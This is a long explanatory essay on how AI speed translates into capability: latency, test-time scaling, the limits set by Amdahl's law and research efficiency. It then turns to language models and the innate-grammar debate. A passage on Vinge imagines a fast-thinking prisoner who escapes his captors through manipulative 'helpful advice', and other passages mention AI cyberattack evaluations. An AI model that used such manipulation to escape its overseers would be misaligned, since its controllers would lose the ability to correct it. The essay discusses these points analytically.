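These numbers are correct, but they don't show that the model thinks 200 or 300 times faster than a person, because much of what it writes is intermediate reasoning. OpenAI's specifications page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a limit of 128,000 tokens per response, and a hard problem can take tens of thousands. A chain of thought of 30,000 tokens takes 40 seconds at 750 tokens a second, and over nine minutes at the standard speed, which is a fourteenth as fast.

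If the answer at the end of those 40 seconds is ten words long, it carries about 50 bits, so the model has delivered a little over one bit a second, slower than most typists. Zheng and Meister's human figures include only final actions, whereas a figure of 3,000 bits a second for a machine includes everything it wrote along the way. The one-bit-per-character estimate is also based on English written by people, and a chain of thought that keeps restating itself would carry fewer bits per character.

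Converting the chain of thought into human time would be just as misleading, because human thought isn't silent speech and its speed can't be measured in words. A narrator would need two hours and twenty minutes to read out thirty thousand tokens, or 22,500 words, but nobody solves a problem by narrating that much to themselves. A mechanic may know from the sound of an engine that a belt is loose before she has put it into words, and a driver who brakes for a child has no sentence in mind.

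A fairer comparison times a person and a model on the same problem, from the question to a correct answer. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) gives figures of this kind for machines, from a Cerebras test on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that mostly require a doctorate in the subject. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes, an average of 16 seconds a question. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, or nearly two minutes a question, with comparable accuracy. If the testers ran several questions at once, each took longer than these averages. Even so, an expert probably couldn't read and answer such a question in 16 seconds, and no single expert could cover all the subjects.

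Er's figures also show how much of the advantage in raw speed disappears in practice. Sol generated tokens 11 times as fast as Fable 5 but finished the exam only seven times as fast. On a benchmark of professional tasks such as legal briefs and financial models, Ultrafast completed the work 5.6 times faster than standard Sol, well short of its 14-fold advantage in raw speed. On such tasks, a model also has to wait for its tools.

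A model can also finish sooner by writing less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of long professional projects while using 22 per cent fewer tokens. At the same generation speed, that cuts writing time by 22 per cent, an improvement that tokens per second doesn't measure.

### Where large models are slower than people

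A model that writes hundreds of words a second can still be slow to begin. Before the first token appears, a request may wait in a queue, and the model has to process the whole context. If it reasons before answering, the user waits for that too. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra took 2.46 seconds to start its answer even at the lowest reasoning effort.

People in conversation react much faster. *Ultra Instinct*, a 2025 essay by a roboticist at the robot maker 1X, estimates that they respond to each other 5 to 10 times a second, picking up a frown or an intake of breath while the other person is still talking. It puts the delay of that year's voice assistants at about half a second to a second, and compares talking to them with a phone call on a bad line. Someone who has to wait for a reply can't easily interrupt or murmur agreement halfway through a sentence.

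Moving a body is harder still. According to the essay, people make about ten decisions a second about where to look and where to place their hands and feet. A robot that matched this would have 100 milliseconds to take in a scene and choose a movement. At 54 tokens a second, a model can write five tokens in that time. At 750, it can write 75, which might be enough. But in a wait of 2.46 seconds a person would make almost 25 such decisions, and a robot would be too late to catch a glass falling off a table.

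Engineers can avoid much of the delay by giving the model a simpler task. OpenAI's Decisions API, announced at the September conference, uses a small model called Luna to choose from a preset list of options, which takes a few tenths of a second according to 凤凰网. Simple controllers can react faster than any person. A robotic hand with a high-speed camera needs almost no intelligence to win every game of rock-paper-scissors, because it can see which shape its opponent is forming and make the winning shape in time. Combining that reaction time with the judgement of a large model is harder. *Ultra Instinct* argues that a good assistant needs both, because it has to notice a brief sign of surprise while remembering an hour of conversation.

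### How far speeds could rise

The essayist Gwern argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that the technology of 2025 was still far from any physical limit. A Cerebras system completed a programming task in 1,500 milliseconds, and Gwern forecasts that the same task could take about 10 milliseconds, which is 150 times faster. At that speed, a model could write and run a program before a message could cross the internet and return. Gwern doubts that anyone will need programs so quickly, but offers the figure as a reason to take seriously machines that are no smarter than people but much faster.

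The forecast assumes that many separate gains can be combined. Programmers could design languages for models to write in, with a vocabulary so large that a whole program takes only a few tokens. Training could compress a long chain of thought into a few passes through the network. Chips could run at far higher clock speeds while immersed in coolant, with the weights built in and no clean division into layers, which would remove some of the waiting that limits present systems. To recover some of the quality lost by making each copy of the model smaller, ten copies could try the task in parallel while another picked the best attempt.

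Taalas has since shown that building the weights into the chip works and brings a large gain, at least for a small model. Shrinking the model is much more doubtful. Gwern imagines halving a model a dozen times, which would take it from 70 billion parameters to about 17 million. For the forecast to hold, a network thousands of times smaller than today's would have to write programs as well as a competent person, and faster hardware would not make that possible.

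## What extra speed buys, and where it stops helping

A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person can do a thousand times as much thinking before any deadline, but this helps only if the extra thinking is useful. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enormously, could ever produce an idea worthy of a person through "a thousand years of doggy living". He evidently thought not, although he allowed that the dog might do better if somebody cleverly rewired its mind first.

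In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) disputes the idea that ever-faster chips will lead to machines far more intelligent than people, arguing that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He argues that human intelligence also takes years of experience and training, and doubts that a higher clock speed can replace them.

Vinge himself took speed seriously. In the same essay he imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the captors, so that three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for them. Vinge thought that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He called a mind that is much faster than a human one but no better "weakly superhuman". He thought it was profoundly different from a strongly superhuman mind, which would also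 be better in kind.

Extra speed helps with tasks that a mind would finish eventually. The prisoner could have planned the escape at ordinary speed, given enough time, but the argument assumes that the dog could never have worked out chess. A competent lawyer might need 120 hours to find every trap in a long contract. At a thousand times her normal speed, she would need about seven minutes, so she could do better than any other lawyer if the client had to sign within the hour.

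In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) goes further in defence of speed, arguing that a faster thinker would score higher on most intelligence tests because they have a time limit. He also thinks a dog with thousands of years of training might learn to play decent chess, since its brain is a neural network much like ours, though nobody has tested this. He points out that an Intel 286, a 1980s processor, is too slow to recognise live speech but could if it ran faster.

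The processor example is weaker than it looks. A speech program on a 286 would still produce the right words, only late, whereas the dog has no chess program to speed up. The point about training is better, because a dog that spent centuries at lessons might change. But the improvement would come from learning, and speed would only reduce the time it took.

### Trying again and again

A fast model can use the time it saves to write a longer chain of thought or to start the problem over. Copies of the model can also make many attempts at once, in which case no single copy has to be fast.

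Suppose a model has a probability q of solving a problem on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>, so the probability of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

With q at 1 per cent and 300 attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is about 95 per cent. A model that almost always fails on a single attempt will therefore almost always produce a right answer among the 300. If q is zero, as with the fast dog, the chance stays at zero however many attempts the model makes.

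Most interesting problems lie between these cases, so it matters how quickly q falls as problems get harder. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measured this for a family of small open models on arithmetic and algorithmic problems of adjustable size. The probability of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the problems grew. If each extra step in a problem halves that probability, it doubles the number of attempts needed, so a thousand times as many attempts lets the model handle problems only about ten steps longer. Larger models could handle larger problems, but doubling a model's size less than doubled the size of problem it could handle.

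Somebody also has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being correct, 300 attempts produce about three correct answers and 297 wrong ones. With a combination lock, the right answer is easy to identify because it opens the lock. Advice on whether to operate on a knee has no such test, so a patient who picks one of the 300 opinions at random still has only a 1 per cent chance of getting a correct one.

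Recent measurements fit this pattern. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code or testing whether a break-in succeeds, and very little where feedback is missing or slow. On a benchmark of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard computing budget.

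The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which is rarely true. Copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge and tend to be misled in the same ways. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem in one half of a set and no chance on the other half, its average success rate is 1 per cent. From that average, the formula predicts that 300 attempts at each problem will solve 95 per cent of the set. The attempts will actually solve almost all of the first half and none of the second, just under 50 per cent in total.

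*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, by the futurist Ramez Naam, argues from existing experiments that more agents solve many problems sooner but add little ability on harder ones, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop. Naam admits that he would like more data. His introduction also mentions a large counterexample: many people credit a swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The underlying model may deserve most of the credit, so this doesn't refute Naam, but it does make it hard to believe that large numbers of agents only save time.

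### Thinking for longer

A longer chain of thought can do something that fresh attempts can't, because each step can build on the last. A model can notice that an approach has failed, work out why and try a different one. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tested how much this helps by controlling how long a model reasoned about 60 problems from a mathematics competition for strong school students. If the model tried to finish early, their program added the word "Wait" to keep it going. At the limit, the program made it answer. These are the results for a small version of DeepSeek-R1:

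| Tokens of thinking | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% |

Accuracy nearly doubled between 500 and 12,000 tokens, but most of the gain came from the first 4,000, and the last 4,000 lowered accuracy slightly. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. On one counting problem, it had the correct answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens. By 8,000, it had switched to 198 after reasoning that it might have counted some cases twice. On an easier set of problems, the simplest questions needed only about 1,500 tokens, and more thinking made the answers worse.

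Prompting a model to continue with "Wait" might lead it to reject a correct answer. So Zhou and colleagues looked at 312 attempts in which the model wrote more than 8,000 tokens without that prompt, and found that accuracy fell with length in those too. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model probably writes more when it can't find the answer. But they also read through 80 switches to a wrong answer, and in 54 of them the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it.

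Newer models can use far more time. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, gave models budgets of millions of tokens per task on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and success rose steadily with the budget. About 8 per cent of the tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and a few took as many as 50 million. On a public benchmark of software tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 per cent.

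A single model would need just over two days to write 10 million tokens at 54 tokens a second, but less than four hours at 750. If an answer is due tomorrow, the faster service can therefore solve problems that the slower one can't, even if both run the same model.

Extra speed brings diminishing returns, however. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The first doubling requires extra tokens equal to the original budget, and the tenth requires 512 times that many. If a doubling adds three points, a machine ten times faster gains about ten points in the same time, and one a thousand times faster gains about 30.

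Using a better model helps more than giving a model more time to think. AISI tested models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by at most 59 per cent. With the budget fixed at 10 million, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest, nearly six times as many.

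Thinking time can make up for some lack of ability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who cuts a model's training compute to a tenth can recover the lost performance by using about 25 times as much compute when the model answers. This works only up to a point. In every release period the analysis covers, performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training levelled off at a higher level.

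AISI saw no levelling off in its network attack, even at 100 million tokens. The type of task may explain the difference, since an attacker finds out at once whether a step has worked. The models may also have changed. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, observes that some now keep improving well past the most computing they used on any one task in training. He considers this a more recent development than long chains of thought, and expects teams of agents and better handling of long contexts to push the limit further. If he is right, the ceilings in Zhou and colleagues' table apply to models that developers have already improved on.

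### When thinking is only part of the work

Even perfect use of thinking time can't save more time than the thinking took. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967, and engineers now call it Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a share p of a project and becomes k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a project takes ten months, of which researchers spend six thinking and four waiting for experiments. If they could think 100 times faster, the result would be:

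1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6/100) = 1 ÷ 0.406 ≈ 2.5

If a project takes six months of thinking and four months of experiments, thinking 100 times faster cuts the thinking to less than two days, but the experiments still take four months. Thinking a million times faster would save less than two more days. A mathematician who spends 99 per cent of a project thinking and 1 per cent waiting for colleagues would finish about 50 times sooner by thinking 100 times faster. The same machine can therefore speed up some fields much more than others.

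In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. They would still have to wait for cells and animals to grow, and they would have to run many experiments in sequence because each depends on the last result. They may also lack data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and cleverer physicists might do little better.

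Other limits on Amodei's list would remain even if experiments were instant. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, tiny measurement errors grow until prediction becomes impossible, and a far more intelligent forecaster could predict only slightly further ahead. Institutions and habits take time to change, and a drug that works still has to go through clinical trials. The laws of physics are absolute, so even a far more intelligent system could not send a signal faster than light.

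Amodei argues that many of these limits are firm in the short run but loosen later, so he doesn't conclude that extra intelligence would achieve little. A machine might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires a live animal, help to build a better particle accelerator, or design shorter trials. In Amdahl's terms, the four months of experiments would also start to shrink.

Amodei's best evidence is the history of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. It comes from a part of the bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. Amodei thinks a few inventions of this kind drive most progress in biology, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. If only the idea was missing, faster thinkers could have had it years earlier.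 But biologists also learned a great deal about bacteria in those 25 years, and it is hard to tell afterwards how much of that knowledge the idea depended on.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei pictures machines much faster than people but should expect them to become radically smarter too. Amodei expects AI to keep improving, but thinks factors other than intelligence will increasingly limit what the improvement achieves. They disagree partly about how far a smarter researcher can get with the same experiments.

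### Getting more from each experiment

According to *You Can't Skip Exploration*, an essay on how people learn and do research, progress depends on how many experiments a researcher runs, how much they learn from each result, and how well they choose what to try. Extra thinking can improve the last two. Someone who has thought hard about which of twenty experiments will settle a question may need to run only two.

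*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in AI research with eight problems, such as choosing data to train a language model or making a model resist malicious prompts. In each attempt, a person or a model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one every time, did the programming. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for 40 hours and had to finish within 120 hours. The human attempts came from 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts tried each problem, and the study compared the models with the best human attempt.

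Efficiency here means how little computing the experiments used to reach a given score. If the expert reached a score after 40 hours on the chip and the model reached it after 20, the model was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The estimate is rough because there were so few problems, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4.

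If a machine working on the ten-month project thought 100 times faster and also chose its experiments well enough to cut the experimenting by a factor of 2.3, the four months of experiments would fall to about seven and a half weeks. The whole project would then go 5.6 times faster instead of 2.5, a larger gain than any further increase in thinking speed could bring.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether more thinking can replace experiments. They required an older model, Opus 5.0, to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment, unless the experiment finished first. The model began to predict results in advance and to list reasons for ending an experiment early. It became 1.38 times as efficient, although the uncertainty is wide enough that the true gain could be zero. Researchers also don't need to run an experiment if they can reliably predict its result. When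 Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones, the best predictions were already about halfway between a naive guess that the last score would repeat and the accuracy that random variation allows.

The advantage may not carry over to a laboratory. In TasteVal, scoring a solution usually took less than ten minutes and gave a clear number. Real research usually has no such scoring method available. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to experts who still had it roughly halved. If Opus 5.5's advantage also halved, the ten-month project would go only 2.8 times faster. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The best experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than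 that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

The models succeeded mostly by combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the research literature in 540 of the models' final solutions or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient attempts. The experts invented nothing new on these problems either, so we can't tell from this test whether more thinking would lead to an idea like using CRISPR to edit genes.

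### Is a faster society more intelligent?

So far we have assumed that the machine runs faster than the world around it. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers a society of simulated people in a simulated world where everything is sped up equally. The inhabitants would notice nothing, since their clocks, conversations and laboratory cultures would all speed up along with their thoughts. If they could see the outside world, it would appear to slow down. Outside observers would see centuries of history pass in an afternoon, though nobody in the society would have become cleverer.

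If only the inhabitants speed up, they have longer to think about everything they observe, and Hutter expects them to make better decisions. But they also run short of new information. To a biologist who thinks 100 times faster than now, a culture that grows in 12 hours seems to take 50 days. Hutter suspects that anyone can do only so much with limited information, which is Amodei's first two limits applied to the machine itself. If only the surroundings speed up, the inhabitants have more information for each decision but less time to weigh it, as when colleagues answer instantly.

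Hutter also asks whether, of two programs that always give the same answers, the faster one is more intelligent. It is hard to say yes for noughts and crosses, because a child who never loses already plays perfectly and a faster player can only finish sooner. But in chess, no computer can search every line to the end of the game, so a program that searches faster can look further ahead in the time allowed and choose a better move. Many AI programs improve with time in this way, so Hutter finds no clear boundary between speed and intelligence. If we judge intelligence by results, a program that answers in an hour outthinks one that gives the same answer in a week whenever somebody needs the answer tomorrow.

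Hutter notes that split seconds decide many sporting events and that the winner takes all, though he offers this as a loose analogy for how much a tiny advantage in intelligence might matter. The point applies more directly to quiz buzzers and share trading, where several competitors may reach the same correct answer but only the first one gains, however small the lead. A trading program that identifies an underpriced share just before its rivals can buy all the shares on offer at that price. A slower investor who understands the company better gets nothing from that trade, but may profit from other shares that the program doesn't identify as underpriced.

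## How machines learn grammar, and the debate over inborn grammar

The speed argument relies on language as evidence that a machine can think as people do. Many linguists thought no general-purpose learner could acquire grammar from examples alone. Language models now write grammatical English on almost any subject, and they learned most of their grammar by predicting the next token.

Pretraining reduces the average error over all the tokens in the training text. For N tokens, this average, the loss, is:

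loss = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) ÷ N

Each p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The formula contains nothing about nouns or verbs, but a network that learns grammar scores better on it because grammar helps to predict words.

Take "The keys to the cabinet are". Suppose one network matches the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", and gives "is" a probability of 30 per cent and "are" only 3 per cent. Another network matches the verb to the subject, "keys", and gives "are" 30 per cent and "is" 3 per cent. When the next word turns out to be "are", the errors are:

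nearest noun: −ln(0.03) ≈ 3.5

subject: −ln(0.30) ≈ 1.2

In most sentences the subject is also the nearest noun, so a network that tracks the subject usually predicts the same verb as one that tracks the nearest noun. If they disagree on one token in a thousand, tracking the subject lowers the average loss by only 0.0023. But a billion tokens of text would contain a million of these verbs, and each one shifts the weights slightly towards tracking the subject.

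Other shortcuts fail in the same way. A network that always used the first noun would get "The gifts from the man win" right and "The man's gifts win" wrong. The linguist Tim Hunter uses these phrases in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024) to show that no rule about word positions can find the subject.

Language models also learn patterns that can hardly be called rules. English speakers say "He drove her crazy" but not "He drove her sad", although "He made her sad" is fine. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* that a language model learns such habits the same way it learns regular grammar, from the contexts in which words occur.

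### Testing grammar with minimal pairs

To test whether a model has learned a point of grammar, researchers compare the probabilities it gives to a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ only on that point, such as "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" and "The keys to the cabinet is rusty". A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives "are" 30 per cent and "is" 3 per cent, and "rusty" is equally likely after both, the correct sentence is ten times as probable. The model's score is the share of pairs in which the correct sentence is more probable, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

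Researchers compare pairs of sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on what it means. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but probably nobody had said it before Noam Chomsky made it famous in 1957. A good model of English might reasonably assign it a lower probability than a sentence with a common grammatical mistake. Using pairs with nearly the same words and meaning removes most of this problem.

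The test may still be too easy. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports the objection that people can reject an ungrammatical sentence without seeing a corrected version beside it.

Asking a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical tests its ability to reason about grammar, which many fluent speakers lack. Some critics told models to suppose that "glart" meant both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing, then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) admit that they weren't sure how to answer, even though they are professional linguists. They asked the latest versions of ChatGPT and Claude and judged the replies excellent.

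### The argument for inborn grammar

Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus says that children hear too little evidence to learn grammar without inborn constraints. The standard example is the forming of yes/no questions. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front: "Will the dog bark?" A child who heard only short examples like this might form any of several rules, and Hunter shows how the simple ones fail:

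- **Move the third word.** "The dog in the corner will bark" becomes "In the dog the corner will bark?"
- **Move the first "will".** "The dog that will chase the cat will bark" becomes "Will the dog that chase the cat will bark?"
- **Move the last "will".** "The dog in the corner will chase the dog that will bark" becomes "Will the dog in the corner will chase the dog that bark?"

The rule that works is to move the "will" that belongs to the main clause. To apply it, a speaker has to treat "the dog that will chase the cat" as a single unit, which linguists call a constituent. Constituents can contain smaller constituents, so the rule depends on hierarchy, not word order. According to Hunter, such rules are found throughout human languages, but no known language has a rule that can be stated only by counting words.

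Proponents of inborn grammar argue that what a child hears is compatible with infinitely many grammars, including ones with rules based on counting words. Yet within a few years, children reliably learn the hierarchical grammar of the adults around them. Proponents conclude that something other than the evidence must rule out the alternatives. Chomsky calls it universal grammar, a set of inborn constraints, specific to language, on the grammars a child can acquire.

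Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) also observe, in *Large language models are not about natural language*, that children can build some grammatical structures without having heard relevant examples, and that at certain stages they use structures that adults around them don't use. Both would be surprising if children only copied patterns from what they heard.

The weakest step in the argument for inborn grammar is the claim that the evidence is too poor. A child can learn about questions from sentences that aren't questions. In "The dog that will chase the cat is hungry, so feed it", "it" stands for the whole phrase "the dog that will chase the cat". A learner who has already grouped those words to understand "it" can use the same group when forming a question, and may find the hierarchical rule simpler than a new rule based on counting.

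Experiments with networks support this reply. Early networks that learned to turn statements into questions often settled on a rule about word order. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) compared five training objectives for transformers trained only on sentences such as "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait". Training them to predict every next token, in both statements and questions, favoured the hierarchical rule. Futrell and Mahowald stress that earlier networks had gone wrong on the same dataset. The sentences were artificial, so the result shows that a general learner can find the hierarchical rule, but not that ordinary speech gives a child enough evidence to find it.

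### Gold's theorem

A theorem that E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 seems to support the case for inborn constraints. Gold imagined a learner that hears an endless series of correct sentences and guesses the grammar after each one. Every sentence of the language turns up eventually, but nobody tells the learner that a sentence is wrong. The learner succeeds if it eventually guesses the right grammar and never abandons it. Gold showed that no learner can succeed on every language in a collection that includes all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.

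A toy example shows why. In Language 1 the only sentence is "ha". Language 2 also allows "ha ha", Language 3 allows up to three "ha"s, and so on. Language ∞ allows any number. A teacher who wants to defeat the learner repeats "ha" until the learner guesses Language 1, then adds "ha ha" until it guesses Language 2, and so on. If the learner always follows, it never settles on a guess, even though the sentences it hears are exactly those of Language ∞. If it instead jumps to Language ∞ after hearing "ha ha ha", the teacher can keep repeating sentences from Language 3. The learner's guess is then too broad, but nothing it hears will ever contradict it.

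English has no longest sentence, and children rarely get reliable correction, so the theorem seems to show that they must start with a restricted set of grammars. The restriction need not be specific to language. It could come from limited memory or a general preference for simple patterns, as long as it makes the set learnable.

The theorem also demands success against every possible teacher, including one who sets out to mislead. Real speakers use sentences with fairly stable frequencies, so a learner can draw conclusions from what it doesn't hear. Suppose a tenth of the sentences in Language ∞ have more than three "ha"s. The chance of hearing a hundred sentences without a single one of these is:

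0.9<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.00003

That is about one in 38,000, so a learner who has heard a hundred shorter sentences can safely settle on a smaller language. A language model does something similar in training. Its probabilities for the next token must add up to one, so giving any to continuations that never occur leaves less for those that do, which raises the loss.

In 1969 James Horning showed that a learner using probabilities could, in principle, identify an important class of grammars from correct sentences alone. His proof assumes unlimited examples and computation, so it doesn't establish whether a child could do this in a few years. A language model can predict and write well without meeting Gold's standard, which requires identifying one exact grammar.

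### The 2023 exchange

The success of ChatGPT turned this old debate into a public quarrel. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, contrasted a child, who develops a grammar from tiny amounts of data, with a program that searches enormous amounts for patterns. They held that such programs are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible" and learn languages that are impossible for humans as easily as real ones.

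They illustrated the weakness with the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. They suggested that a program might well conclude that John refuses to talk to people, by analogy with "John ate", in which John does the eating. They reported no test in which a program had made this mistake.

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi drew the opposite conclusion from the same technology. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024), he argues that the models are genuine theories of language and that they undermine strong claims that language is innate. In an earlier manuscript, which circulated in 2023, he went further and argued that they undermine "virtually every strong claim" made by Chomsky's school.

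In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) replied that children become fluent after hearing several orders of magnitude less language than the models need, and called this the central mystery. But some linguists conceded part of the argument. In *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, Chesi (2025) calls Piantadosi's dismissal of Chomsky ruthless but deserved, and accepts that evidence against the poverty of the stimulus partly supports it.

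Bolhuis and colleagues still hold that a program that calculates probabilities over strings of words can't form the hierarchical structures that give sentences their meaning. Futrell and Mahowald answer that training on strings does not limit a learner to representing strings. Children learn from a stream of sound, yet nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. A grammar can also be both hierarchical and probabilistic, so researchers have to test whether a network has learned one.

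### Experiments with impossible languages

Chomsky's claim about impossible languages was easier to test than most claims in the debate. In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) altered a collection of English text in 12 ways that break the patterns of human languages, and made three nearly normal versions for comparison. They then trained GPT-2 small, a model design from 2019, from scratch five times on each version.

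Some versions shuffled the tokens of each sentence, either at random or in a fixed order that depended on the sentence's length. Others shuffled tokens only within small groups, or put every other token first, so that "They clean his very messy bookshelf" became roughly "They his messy clean very bookshelf". Two versions reversed all or part of each sentence. The last two replaced the verb's singular or plural ending with a marker four tokens or four words later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S".

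Kallini and colleagues measured learning by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 23 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 23 equally likely tokens. On 10,000 test sentences, the normal versions had the lowest perplexity. The random shuffle had the highest, followed by the shuffles that depended on length. Shuffling within small groups raised perplexity less, and reversing the text or moving the markers raised it very little.

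A closer test of the markers compared pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the marker was present. The models predicted markers best when these came straight after the verb, but also learned to predict them four tokens or four words later. GPT-2 therefore learned, though less well, a kind of rule that linguists say no human language has.

Kallini and colleagues explain the pattern by information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to appear close together. Human languages have this property, and models that predict the next token seem to learn more easily from text that has it. If so, a general learner has a bias that suits human language even though nobody built grammar into it.

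Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, think the impossible languages that models struggle to learn prove little. A random shuffle has no word order to learn, and a shuffle that depends on sentence length amounts to a separate language for each length. Any learner would find either difficult. They consider the impossible languages that models learn easily more important, because a model that readily learns even some of them lacks the constraints that Chomsky attributes to children.

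Hunter found a flaw in the comparison that seemed closest to Chomsky's point. The normal version put the marker right after the verb, while the counting version put it four words later and may have been harder only because of that distance. A fair test would compare counting with a hierarchical rule that also moves the marker away from the verb, perhaps to the end of the verb's object. In "He clean the bookshelf with glee", the counting rule puts the marker after "glee" and the hierarchical rule puts it after "bookshelf".

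Experiments in other languages have given mixed results. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages, using translations of the same sentences. In 11 of them, the real language had a lower average perplexity than all its altered versions throughout training. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens made no significant difference. But lightly shuffled English had a lower perplexity than real Russian, Turkish or Arabic. A classifier used to separate real from impossible languages by perplexity scored 0.75, where 1 would be perfect.

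Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found no consistent preference for human languages. They compared nine real languages with six altered versions of each, and the real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. This count gives small and large differences equal weight, and in many pairs the learning curves almost coincided. Ziv and colleagues also divided text into tokens differently and used different training settings. They admit that these choices could have changed the result, but argue that a real preference shouldn't depend on them.

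Studies disagree about how hard fully reversed text is for language models to learn. Kallini and colleagues found it slightly harder than normal English, while Ziv and colleagues found that GPT-2 failed to favour the real language over its reversal in seven of nine cases. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final loss of 1.81 on reversed text and 0.83 on normal text, a very large gap, though from a single training run for each. The difference depends so much on the set-up that it is hard to base a theory of grammar on it.

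### What happens in larger models

GPT-2 small has just over 100 million weights, so a preference it shows might disappear in a better learner. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated many of the tests with models of up to 14 billion weights. The table shows the percentage by which each alteration raised perplexity compared with the matching normal English.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights |
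|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 91.8 | 39.3 |
| Shuffle fixed by length | 58.3 | 36.6 | 17.0 |
| Every other token first | 30.3 | 15.0 | 10.1 |
| Marker four words late | 32.9 | 13.2 | 1.2 |
| Part of sentence reversed | 9.9 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Whole sentence reversed | 1.1 | −0.5 | – |

Except for the random shuffle, every gap is smaller in the larger models, and the counting rule produces only a very small gap in the largest one. This is mathematically expected, because anyone who knows the rule behind one of these alterations can recover the original sentence. The altered text therefore contains the same information as the normal text, and a perfect predictor would have the same perplexity on both. The gap measures a weakness in the learner, so it should shrink as the learner improves.

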